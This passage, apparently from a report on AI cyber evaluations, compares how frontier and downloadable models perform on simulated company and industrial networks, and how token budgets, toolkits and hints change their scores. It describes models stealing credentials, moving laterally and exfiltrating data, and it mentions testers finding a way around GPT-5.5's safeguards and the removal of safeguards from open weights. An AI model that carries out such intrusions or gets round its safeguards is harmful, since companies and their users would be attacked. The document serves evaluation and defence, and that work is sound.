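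One reason was that the suite had become too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. The models failed so rarely that the results gave little information about where their success rate would begin to fall.

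The estimates are also weak because AISI has few human timings for the six longest tasks, and an unusual task could shift the result. The trend before Mythos Preview depends less on any single model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, excluding Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study that tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

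AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, re-estimated the horizons with a limit of 50 million tokens per task. This raised the strongest model's horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend among models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper, which would make the doubling time about five eighths as long. The 14-hour figure is longer than any task in the suite AISI described in May, so it relies on extrapolating beyond the tasks' lengths. AISI had listed no newer post on cyber time horizons by 25 November 2026.

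| Estimate | Success rate | Token limit | Horizon of leading models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | Not stated | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Not stated | Not stated | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 2.5 million | Not stated | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 2 million | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
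| AISI, July 2026 | 80% | 2.5 million | About 2 hours | Not stated |
| AISI, July 2026 | 80% | 50 million | About 14 hours | Not stated |

None of these time horizons directly measures the ability to attack across a network. AISI left its ranges out of the calculation because it had only two. A 12-hour puzzle tests sustained work, but only on a single problem.

### How results depend on the token budget

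The difference between 2 hours and 14 hours came from the test conditions; the model was the same. Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to think that a larger token budget would make little difference. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many older models soon stopped improving even with more tokens, because they lost track of their situation, failed to recover from errors and planned poorly.

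In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI could not precisely separate the model's contribution from that of the scaffold, which summarised older text to make long runs possible. But with the same type of scaffold, newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

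AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 55% would require 1.25 billion tokens.

Longer tasks also need larger token budgets. AISI compared the time skilled people needed for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The two followed a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. The trend varied a lot, but it means that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first and can make an agent look worse at sustained work than it is. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget of less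 than 30 million tokens.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues kept the attack path the same but increased the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50. Completion rates fell by roughly 10 percentage points for all four models, and the agents made 51% to 74% more tool calls. On the largest networks, Kimi-K3's median run took 56.7 of the 60 minutes allowed, so the time limit may have caused some of its failures there.

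A claim that a model "cannot" finish a task should therefore include the token budget used in the test. If the success rate was still rising at the limit, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores were still improving by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's CTFs, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

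A flat curve is better evidence that an agent lacks the ability, but only under the conditions of the test. McFadyen and colleagues warn that poor handling of old text, turn limits or a weak scaffold can also flatten a curve. The tests could also overstate ability, because AISI told agents whether they had completed the task. This protects agents from stopping early with a false result, but an attacker would need another way to check.

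Cost also limits long attacks, though not very much so far. A run of 100 million tokens on an AISI range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Many criminal groups could afford far more than the test allowed. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $85 and one in ten succeeds, the cost per success is $850. This figure falls as a larger token budget per attempt allows more successes, then rises once the extra tokens only prolong runs that would fail anyway.

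### Whether autonomy is the real bottleneck

Older models gained little from more time, while newer ones began to complete longer attacks when they could keep working productively. This supports the view that long-horizon autonomy was a bottleneck in 2025. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, from September 2026 or earlier, revises the company's previous assessment and says that models can now chain single tasks into full operations.

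A rival view is that the real constraint is finding vulnerabilities, getting access to the target or avoiding detection. The results from Jiang and colleagues give some support to the first. For all four models, more runs failed at the first machine than at the next two combined, even though the agents knew which vulnerabilities were present. Agents succeeded much less often without that information. Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of paths with only the entry address and the objective, and 55.7% when also given the network layout, the known vulnerabilities and the necessary credentials. But a path of three machines is short, so the benchmark measures difficulty with exploits better than difficulty with long operations. Experiments with Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's broad instructions into detailed commands, test the question in a different way.

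Finding flaws in real products appears harder still. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a benchmark of real software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top tier. GPT-6 Astra also completed Zero Energy, so a model can sustain a long intrusion and still fail to break into many products.

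The Zero Energy range required both persistence and research skill. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. During these runs, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the range, but this alone doesn't show which of the two abilities it lacked.

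Ranges provide less evidence about access and stealth. In AISI's account of Zero Energy, quoted by Mathur, a real attacker would still have to gain initial access, deal with the developer's safeguards, and avoid or outpace a security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. How much these obstacles limit a real attacker depends partly on the attacker's money, skills and choice of targets.

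Stealth and autonomy are also connected, because an active defender makes errors harder to recover from. The agent that succeeds at 95% of steps completes 92% of chains when it can retry each failure freely. If a defender throws it out of the network after half of its failed first attempts, it completes only about 43%. If every failure gets it thrown out, the completion rate falls back to 19%. Skill at each step therefore matters more against an active defender than on a range where mistakes only use up tokens.

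## Experiments on research ranges

A researcher can locate an agent's weakness by changing one condition of a test at a time. If an agent does much better once other software writes its commands, writing commands was part of its problem. An agent that does no better with a map of the network was not failing for lack of one. University groups in the United States and China published such experiments between January 2025 and August 2026, varying the tools, the information given to the agent, the size of the network and the length of the attack.

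### Incalmo and the Equifax simulation

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. The most realistic one copies the layout, services and weaknesses of the network that attackers breached at Equifax, the US credit-reporting company, in 2017. Two web servers face the internet, and 48 databases behind them hold the data. An agent has to break into a web server, find the stored credentials for the databases, then log in to each database and copy its contents. A second network is based on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company, and the agent has to reach machines that control physical equipment. The others use common company layouts or simple shapes, such as a chain in which each machine holds the credentials for the next.

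In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) first tested three models that wrote their own commands. Each model had five trials per network, on an attacking machine with all the necessary tools. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got any data out, taking one file of 25 in one trial on one network. PentestGPT, a system in which a person runs the commands that a model suggests, got nothing in three trials per network. The researchers could not test OpenAI's o1, because a safeguard stopped it from carrying out attacks.

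The researchers used attack graphs to find out where the models went wrong. An attack graph is a diagram of the states an attacker can reach, such as control of a web server, and the actions that lead from one state to the next. The graph for the Equifax simulation has 246 states. Even in their best trials, the models reached between 1% and 30% of the states across the ten networks.

The researchers then sorted every command from two of the networks by comparing it with an attack they had worked out by hand. Depending on the model and the network, 28% to 81% of the commands were irrelevant, such as attempts to guess passwords where guessing could not work. This share overstates how badly the models chose, because an attacker who doesn't know a network has to test some ideas that fail. Another 9% to 32% of the commands had a useful purpose but the wrong details, for example a scan whose settings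 made it miss vulnerabilities. In 30 runs, the models wrote only 235 commands that were both relevant and correct, and all but six of those only found machines on the network.

The researchers responded by building Incalmo, a toolkit that sits between the model and the network. The model chooses from five broad tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, raising its access rights, searching a machine, and copying data out. Incalmo turns the choice into commands, runs them and reports the result. It also records the machines and credentials found so far and can work out possible routes to a target. At Harrow Optics, the model would choose to move from the web server to the file server, and Incalmo would pick a method and carry it out.

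With Incalmo, models reached every goal in five of the ten networks, such as copying the data from all 48 databases in the Equifax simulation, and at least one goal in four more. The researchers tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with five trials per network and 75 minutes per trial. All six models copied some of the Equifax data, and four copied all of it. Those four reached over 99% of the states in that attack graph, compared with 0.8% when they wrote their own commands.

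These totals use the best result from any model in any trial, so a network counted as fully compromised after one success in 30 attempts. Full success was rarely repeatable. Claude 3.5 Haiku fully compromised the Colonial Pipeline network in all five trials, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in four of five on the Equifax simulation, but no other pairing of model and network was nearly as consistent.

### Planning and execution

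These results seem to show that the models could plan an attack but couldn't execute it. The researchers tested this by removing parts of Incalmo. In one version, the models kept the record of the network and the route finder, but had 19 ready-made small actions in place of the five broad tasks. These actions, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular flaw, matched the ones Incalmo uses to carry out the broad tasks. No model reached any goal on any network.

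Even when given small actions that already worked, the models could not combine several of them to move from one machine to the next, so mistyped commands were not their only problem. The restricted list of actions may also have hindered them, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had at least copied one file when it could write any command.

In another version, the models kept the five broad tasks but could not consult the record or the route finder directly. They fully or partly succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. The broad tasks still used both services internally, so this version doesn't show how the models would have done without them.

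Broad tasks also give the model fewer chances to fail, because it makes one decision and tested software carries it out. Incalmo made more difference than model size. The smaller models from each company fully compromised five networks with Incalmo, while the larger ones fully compromised none without it.

Incalmo took over part of the planning as well as the execution. It matched exploits to flaws and could calculate a route to a target. The model still had to decide which machine to attack next and when to stop, and it often decided badly. In many partially successful runs, the model reached one goal and quit, although it could have requested more routes from Incalmo. The one network on which every model failed required a scan from outside and then a second scan from inside. The best models never ran the second scan because they pursued other targets instead.

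The toolkit had only five exploits, and Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of its tools with these scenarios in mind, so an attacker would have to extend it to threaten real networks. None of the simulated networks had active defences. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tools can make a failing model succeed, but weaker evidence about what the same models could have done to an unfamiliar company.

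### The Equifax simulation without the toolkit

In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed the Equifax simulation in two of five trials using only an ordinary command line and standard security tools. The model scanned the web server for about two minutes and identified its software. Without looking anything up, it then wrote a working exploit for a flaw published in 2017, the same flaw that led to the real Equifax breach. It found the database credentials and reached the databases through the web server.

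Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed this test differently. In the run that Anthropic describes, the older model searched its own attacking machine for files, decided that the environment was too restricted and gave up without scanning the target network. Anthropic concludes that the model could reason about strategy when the toolkit handled the details, but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems alone. But giving up before looking at the target is a failure of judgement, which better exploit skills would not have fixed. Incalmo may have prevented this failure by limiting the model to five tasks, one of which was scanning a network.

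Without the toolkit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of the nine ranges that Anthropic tested. The flaw in the Equifax simulation is among the best documented of the past decade, so recalling it is weak evidence of how the model would fare against an obscure one. The standard for "completed" may also be lower here than in the original experiment. The example run lists at least two database files, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Incalmo copied all 48.

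Even so, the comparison weakens any safety argument that relies on models lacking a good toolkit. People had to supply the knowledge and the working commands in the first experiment, but a later general-purpose model could sometimes supply both on at least one of the same networks.

### AgentCyberRange: what hints change

*AgentCyberRange*, which researchers at Fudan University published in June 2026, varied how much information the agent had at the start. Liu and colleagues tested six systems, each a model inside a commercial coding scaffold such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. All six had the same attacking machine, the usual security tools and brief instructions for using them. Each system attempted every task three times at each level of information.

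The benchmark has two parts. In the web part, agents look for 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, including WordPress. Eighteen of the flaws were zero-days when the researchers collected them, 56 were already public, and the researchers planted the other 36. Each attempt could last up to 150 steps. An agent scores only if its attack has a visible effect, such as revealing a secret value from a database, and targets the page with the listed flaw. The second requirement stops an agent from getting credit for one flaw by exploiting another of the same type.

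The network part uses the eight ranges, which have 156 internal machines in total. It is called post-exploitation, a term that usually refers to what an attacker does after getting in, but here the agent starts outside and must first take over an entry machine. The agent then tries to control as many machines as it can within 500 steps and two hours. The score is the share of targets taken across all eight ranges. Most of the 156 machines are decoys. The published percentages fit a total of 41 scored targets, so a score of 31.7% would be 13 targets.

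The table gives the average success rate over three attempts, in per cent.

| Model | Web: address only | Web: plus flawed pages | Web: plus type of flaw | Network: entry address only | Network: plus map | Network: plus weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
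| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

On web applications, the main obstacle was finding the right page. GPT-5.5's success rate doubled when the researchers told it which pages contained flaws, but barely rose further when they also told it the type of flaw. Agents tended to stay on the obvious pages and miss those that appear only after certain steps, such as logging in or starting an order. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six interactions away.

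Inside networks, a map alone barely helped. GPT-5.5 gained less than one percentage point, and three of the other systems scored slightly lower with it. With so few targets, succeeding on one more in a single attempt changes the average by about 0.8 points, so small differences in these columns mean little. Details of the weaknesses had a clearer effect. They nearly tripled Claude Opus 4.7's score and raised GPT-5.5's by almost 14 points, though GPT-5.5 still missed more than half of the targets.

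Liu and colleagues examined why runs failed. Agents wasted many steps on machines with nothing to exploit, where an experienced tester would have judged which ones were worth the effort. They also failed to use the machines they had already taken over. One path began with a company's wiki server. The agent had to search the wiki for credentials, use them to read the company's source code, and find an unpublished flaw in the code that gave access to the next machine. Agents took over the wiki server but did not search it systematically, so they never got the credentials. Ghanem had expected people and models to differ in this kind of patient searching.

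PentestGPT-V2, a newer system designed for security testing, did not help with that path, failing on the same cases with the same budget. This result is compatible with Incalmo's because the two tools address different problems. Incalmo searches a machine's key directories whenever the model asks for information about the machine. A scaffold that leaves the model to decide where to look and what the findings mean does not correct this weakness.

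The benchmark can also miss abilities, because it scores only a fixed list of 110 flaws. GPT-5.5 discovered a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI, that would let an attacker write files where they shouldn't be. It earned no points because the flaw was not on the list. A low score is therefore poor evidence that an agent cannot find other flaws.

### Unstable runs and honeypots

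Agents often got different results when they repeated a task. GPT-5.5 captured 31.7% of the network targets in an average attempt, but captured 43.9% in at least one of its three attempts. On the web applications, the figures were 16.1% and 28.2%. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent of the six systems there, yet 14 of the 31 flaws it found turned up in only one attempt.

These pairs of figures also show that luck explains only part of the results. If GPT-5.5 had had an independent 31.7% chance at every network target in every attempt, it would have taken about 68% of the targets at least once. If its results had been perfectly repeatable, the figure would have stayed at 31.7%. The actual figure, 43.9%, is closer to the second case, so GPT-5.5 took some targets fairly reliably and kept missing others. More attempts would help an attacker, but much less than a simple calculation from the average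 would predict.

In one range, GPT-5.5's success depended on its choice of tool. It failed to compromise a vulnerable service with a standard attack program, but in another attempt it wrote its own exploit for the same service and took control of the machine. An evaluator who saw only one attempt could have concluded either that the model had the skill or that it lacked it, depending on which attempt they saw.

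Some of the ranges contained honeypots, decoy services that reveal intruders because legitimate users have no reason to touch them. Liu and colleagues report that agents repeatedly triggered them and left warnings in the logs. They also report that agents could adapt when antivirus software deleted their files, and quickly regained access. Both findings come from reading the logs. The researchers do not count how often either happened or work out how many attacks an alert security team would have stopped, so the results do not show how much detection would have hindered the agents.

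### RangeBench: depth, size and information

Networks in the earlier experiments differed in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much the length of an attack matters. RangeBench isolates this factor. Jiang and colleagues published it in August 2026, along with RangeFactory, the software that builds it. RangeBench contains 287 attack chains, each leading through three vulnerable machines in three sections of a network. The researchers placed each chain in networks of four sizes, for a total of 1,148 ranges.

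An agent can reach each machine after the first only by compromising the one before it. The researchers recorded how far each run got, so they could compare success after one, two and three machines without changing the starting point. They ran each of four models once per range at each level of information, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour per run.

At the first level of information, the agent knew only the entry address and the objective. The second level added a map, and the third added the services, their known flaws and any credentials needed. The success rates below are percentages. The columns for depth and network size come from runs with the most information.

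| Model | First machine taken | All three taken | All three, smallest network | All three, largest network | All three, address only | All three, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8 | 55.7 | 60.8 | 50.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 36.0 | 10.8 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8 | 36.2 | 40.9 | 30.6 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3 | 23.5 | 29.0 | 19.2 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

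Every model succeeded less often at greater depth, but the third machine was not obviously harder than the second. Kimi-K3 took the second machine in 64.2% of its runs, which was 87% of the runs that had taken the first. It went on to take the third in 87% of the runs that had taken the second. Three machines are too few to show whether this rate would hold over a longer attack.

These figures also don't show whether agents failed because they lost track of the operation or because they lacked the skill for the next exploit. Jiang and colleagues point out that telling these causes apart would require runs that start from a standard foothold deeper in the network. If an agent did just as well from the third machine onward when it started there as when it had to reach that machine first, the length of the attack would not be the problem.

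The information supplied made a much bigger difference than depth did. In both benchmarks, a map alone helped little, but details of the weaknesses helped a lot. Those details helped more in RangeBench, partly because its top level also supplies credentials. That level names public flaws too, which may prompt a model to recall an attack from its training data. The experiment changed all of these together, so its results can't show which mattered most.

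A larger set of Kimi-K3 runs, which the researchers collected as material for training future agents, shows where in the attack the information helped.

| Outcome of Kimi-K3 runs | Address only | With map | With map, flaws and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine taken | 53.7% | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| One or two taken | 31.2% | 32.6% | 18.0% |
| All three taken | 15.1% | 19.9% | 55.7% |

With full information, the agent took over at least one machine in 74% of runs, and about three quarters of those runs finished the attack. With only the address, it took over at least one machine in 46% of runs, and a third of those finished. An agent with little information had trouble getting in and much more trouble continuing. The results for depth came from runs in which the researchers had already told the agent where the flaws were. A real intruder usually has to find them, so a smaller share of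 real attacks would probably get from the first machine to the last.

The fall of about 10 points between the smallest and largest networks is less certain. The four versions of each chain are not independent tests, so the researchers treated the 287 chains as their sample. They calculated the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes almost nothing about how the results are distributed. At 95% confidence, the margin on a success rate measured over *G* chains is √(ln(2/0.05) / (2*G*)), or 8 percentage points for 287 chains. The margin on a difference between two rates is twice that, 16 points, so Kimi-K3's fall of 10.6 points could be anything from a fall of 26.6 to a rise of 5.4.

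This bound is deliberately cautious. All four models did worse at every increase in size, so a real effect is more likely than the bound implies. The same 16-point margin applies to the ranking of the models. No model beat the one below it by that much, and only repeated runs could show whether the order is stable.

The way ranges were selected probably made RangeBench easier. The researchers rejected every range that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could not complete even when given the attack procedures. When Kimi-K3 tried 150 of the rejected ranges, it completed 12, so the selection removed some that were solvable and presumably difficult. All the attack chains are linear, and none involves the Windows accounts and permissions that matter in most company networks. Success rates on RangeBench measure performance on short attacks through known flaws, mostly with generous guidance.

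### Why government tests reported completions in the same months

In April 2026, two months before *AgentCyberRange* appeared, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step company network in three of ten attempts. The tests behind the academic results from June and August differed from AISI's in almost every respect that affects a score, which may be why the results seem hard to reconcile.

One difference is the choice of models. Neither university group tested Claude Mythos Preview. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Luna and three Chinese models, two of which, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also trailed the leading Claude models in AISI's tests. The choice of models may account for much of the gap for RangeBench, but it explains less for *AgentCyberRange*, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

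Budgets also differed. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 averaged 85 minutes and 37.4 "M", presumably millions of tokens, per attempt on the network ranges, well below AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. RangeBench stopped every run after an hour. Neither university group repeated its tests with a much larger budget.

The academic groups also did less to draw out the models' full ability. Liu and colleagues used commercial coding scaffolds and ordinary access to the models, while AISI commonly tests with the developers' cyber filters switched off. Tests with ordinary access show what a member of the public might get from a model, while AISI's tests come closer to showing what the model can do.

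The ranges themselves are harder to compare. Agents in *AgentCyberRange* had to break in from outside, pick out the useful machines from many decoys, and in some ranges cope with a simulated defender, which AISI's network lacked. But RangeBench was easier in other ways, since its attacks crossed only three machines and the agents often knew the flaws in advance.

Finally, the headline numbers measure different things. Three completions in ten attempts is a success rate on one network, while 31.7% is an average over the targets in eight ranges. The leading agents took nearly every machine in some of those eight ranges and got no further than the entry point in others. An agent that captured two networks completely and nothing in six others of the same size would score 25%, despite having carried out two full attacks.

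## Government tests on weakly defended networks

Until April 2026, no AI model had completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which AISI tests attacks from start to finish. By August at least five had, including one that anyone can download. The network has deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, so these results show what the models can do to an easy target.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

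AISI connects the agent to the network at the start but, according to The Decoder, gives it no credentials. At Harrow Optics, this would be like plugging the attacker's computer into an office network socket without giving the attacker a password. The agent doesn't have to get onto the network, but it still has to explore it and break into a first machine.

The 32 steps are checkpoints in a largely fixed order. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the agent starts with reconnaissance and an attack on a web application, then steals credentials and moves laterally through the network. Next it has to reverse engineer software, take over a command-and-control system (software for controlling machines remotely) and compromise the system the company uses to build and release its own programs. Finally, it exfiltrates data. Later checkpoints need longer sequences of actions and more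 specialist knowledge, so an agent at step 16 has done much less than half the work.

McFadyen and colleagues group the steps into nine milestones. Because there are no defenders and no penalty for raising alarms, an agent can scan every machine and fail repeatedly, losing only tokens. AISI checks transcripts by hand for cheating, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no known case in which cheating inflated a published result.

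### Results on The Last Ones

The table combines AISI's own posts, press reports of GPT-5.5's first result, and the July report on a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). A dash means the text of these reports gives no figure.

| Reported | Model | Attempts | Token limit per attempt | Completions | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
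| April 2026 | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 each | 10 million | 0 | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 each, then 5 each | 10 million, then 100 million | 0 | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 10, then 5 | 10 million, then 100 million | 0 | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 10 | 100 million | 0 | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 100 million | 0 | 16 |
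| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 100 million | 3 | 22 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, first report | 10 | – | 2 | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, second report | 10 | 100 million | 3 | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 100 million | 6 | – |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10 | 100 million | 0 | – |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 10 | 100 million | 0 | 11 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 10 | 100 million | 1 | 17 |
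| July 2026 | Leading US models, unnamed | 10 each | – | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

AISI stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens, a lower limit than it gave some other models. No model it has tested has finished with so few tokens. A higher limit probably would not have let these two finish, because models released around the same time usually gained little from extra tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs. Its three completed runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's overall average. Most of the difference between the two models therefore came from the three runs in which Mythos Preview finished the attack.

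Claude Opus 4.6 might also have finished occasionally if AISI had run it more often. A model with a 10% chance of success in each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish in these tests, but there were too few attempts to conclude that no earlier model could.

### The two results for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 also completed the range within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, a result AISI announced on 30 April. In May, AISI gave the figure as 3 of 10.

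Both figures come from AISI, and each covers ten attempts. The May post says its Claude results come from a newer version of Mythos Preview, but it mentions no newer version of GPT-5.5 and doesn't explain the extra completion. AISI may have run a second set of ten attempts, or it may have revised or extended some of the original runs. The figures can be combined into 5 of 20 only if the two sets are separate.

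The discrepancy matters little for judging GPT-5.5. If its true chance of success were 25%, ten attempts would produce exactly two completions about 28% of the time and exactly three about 25% of the time. The first Mythos Preview's apparent lead is uncertain for the same reason. It finished one more run than GPT-5.5 according to the first report and the same number according to the second.

More importantly, models from two companies completed the range in the same month. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. AISI also raised the possibility that offensive skill was emerging as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, developers could produce models with more offensive skill without intending to, and further gains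 could follow quickly. Two models are weak evidence for that explanation, because both companies may also have trained their models on security tasks.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's other range of this kind, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It tests attacks on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. An attacker usually has to go through ordinary office computers to reach them. If Harrow Optics had a fourth subnet for its glass furnace controllers, an agent starting in the office would first have to steal credentials and move between machines, much as it did to reach the lens designs.

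In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so AISI warned that the result does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking operational technology (OT). GPT-5.5 did not complete the range either.

If an agent cannot finish the IT section, the evaluator learns nothing about its OT skill. Starting some runs next to the industrial controllers would measure that skill separately.

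The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish both ranges. AISI reported this in May but did not describe how the model got past the IT sections or what it did after reaching the controllers. The newer version also completed The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one. With only ten attempts per version, that difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, but the first completions of Cooling Tower also suggest the model improved.

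Both versions were called Mythos Preview. Developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and AISI notes that a later checkpoint can substantially change estimates of what the best models can do. A test result therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested. In the tests AISI reported in April, Mythos Preview did not complete an attack on an industrial network, but the next version AISI tested did.

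### Kimi K3 and downloadable models

Every model that had completed The Last Ones by June was closed, meaning that people could use it only through services its developer controlled. But when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it planned to publish the model's weights later that month. TechInformed reports that the company has since done so, under a licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute them.

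AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The other nine attempts averaged about 15 steps. CAISI describes Kimi K3's result as significantly below that of the leading US models, which averaged 28.5 steps. CAISI says that four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, but does not name them. The best two completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The score of 6 may belong to the newer Mythos Preview.

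Kimi K3 was much weaker at developing exploits. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it never ran code of its choice on the target. The leading models did so on an average of 20 vulnerabilities. The Last Ones has a planted attack path, so an agent can complete it without being able to turn a browser flaw into a full takeover.

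Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar contrast. Kimi K3 kept track of its attacks, interpreted its tools' output correctly and recovered from failed approaches, which made it much more reliable over long tasks than the downloadable models Irregular had tested before. But it produced no verified solutions on FrontierCyber, the benchmark of real products with no planted flaws.

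A 10% completion rate can still be a concern because an attacker can repeat the attempt. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. The developer of a closed model might notice the early failures and ban the account. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on private computers, its developer cannot see the attempts.

The developer also cannot withdraw the model. AISI notes that once a model's weights are public, people can remove its safeguards, copy it and share it, and the developer can no longer monitor them. Safeguards on closed models can also fail. According to Digital Watch, AISI's testers found a way around GPT-5.5's protections that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI could respond by changing the protections for all users, which Moonshot cannot do for copies that other people already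 have. However, a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether OpenAI's final version worked.

CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. For an ordinary user, the gap between what the US models and Kimi K3 can do is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 28.5 steps and 17.

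Someone will probably also get better results from Kimi K3 than this test did. People can train the downloaded model further on security tasks or build a better scaffold for it without Moonshot's permission or help. However, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Even at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, so an attacker would have to rent or own specialised hardware to run it privately.

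In July, AISI estimated from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability. It regarded this interval as time for defenders to prepare. Kimi K3, which completed the range, was released 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first closed model to do so. By average steps, however, Kimi K3 resembled Claude Opus 4.6, which was about five months old at the time. The five-month estimate of the lag is more reliable because it uses all ten runs rather than one success.

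### What AISI concluded

After the first completions, AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access to the network. CAISI described Kimi K3 in nearly the same words, but added that somebody had to direct the model to attack. A real company as poorly protected as Harrow Optics would fit this description.

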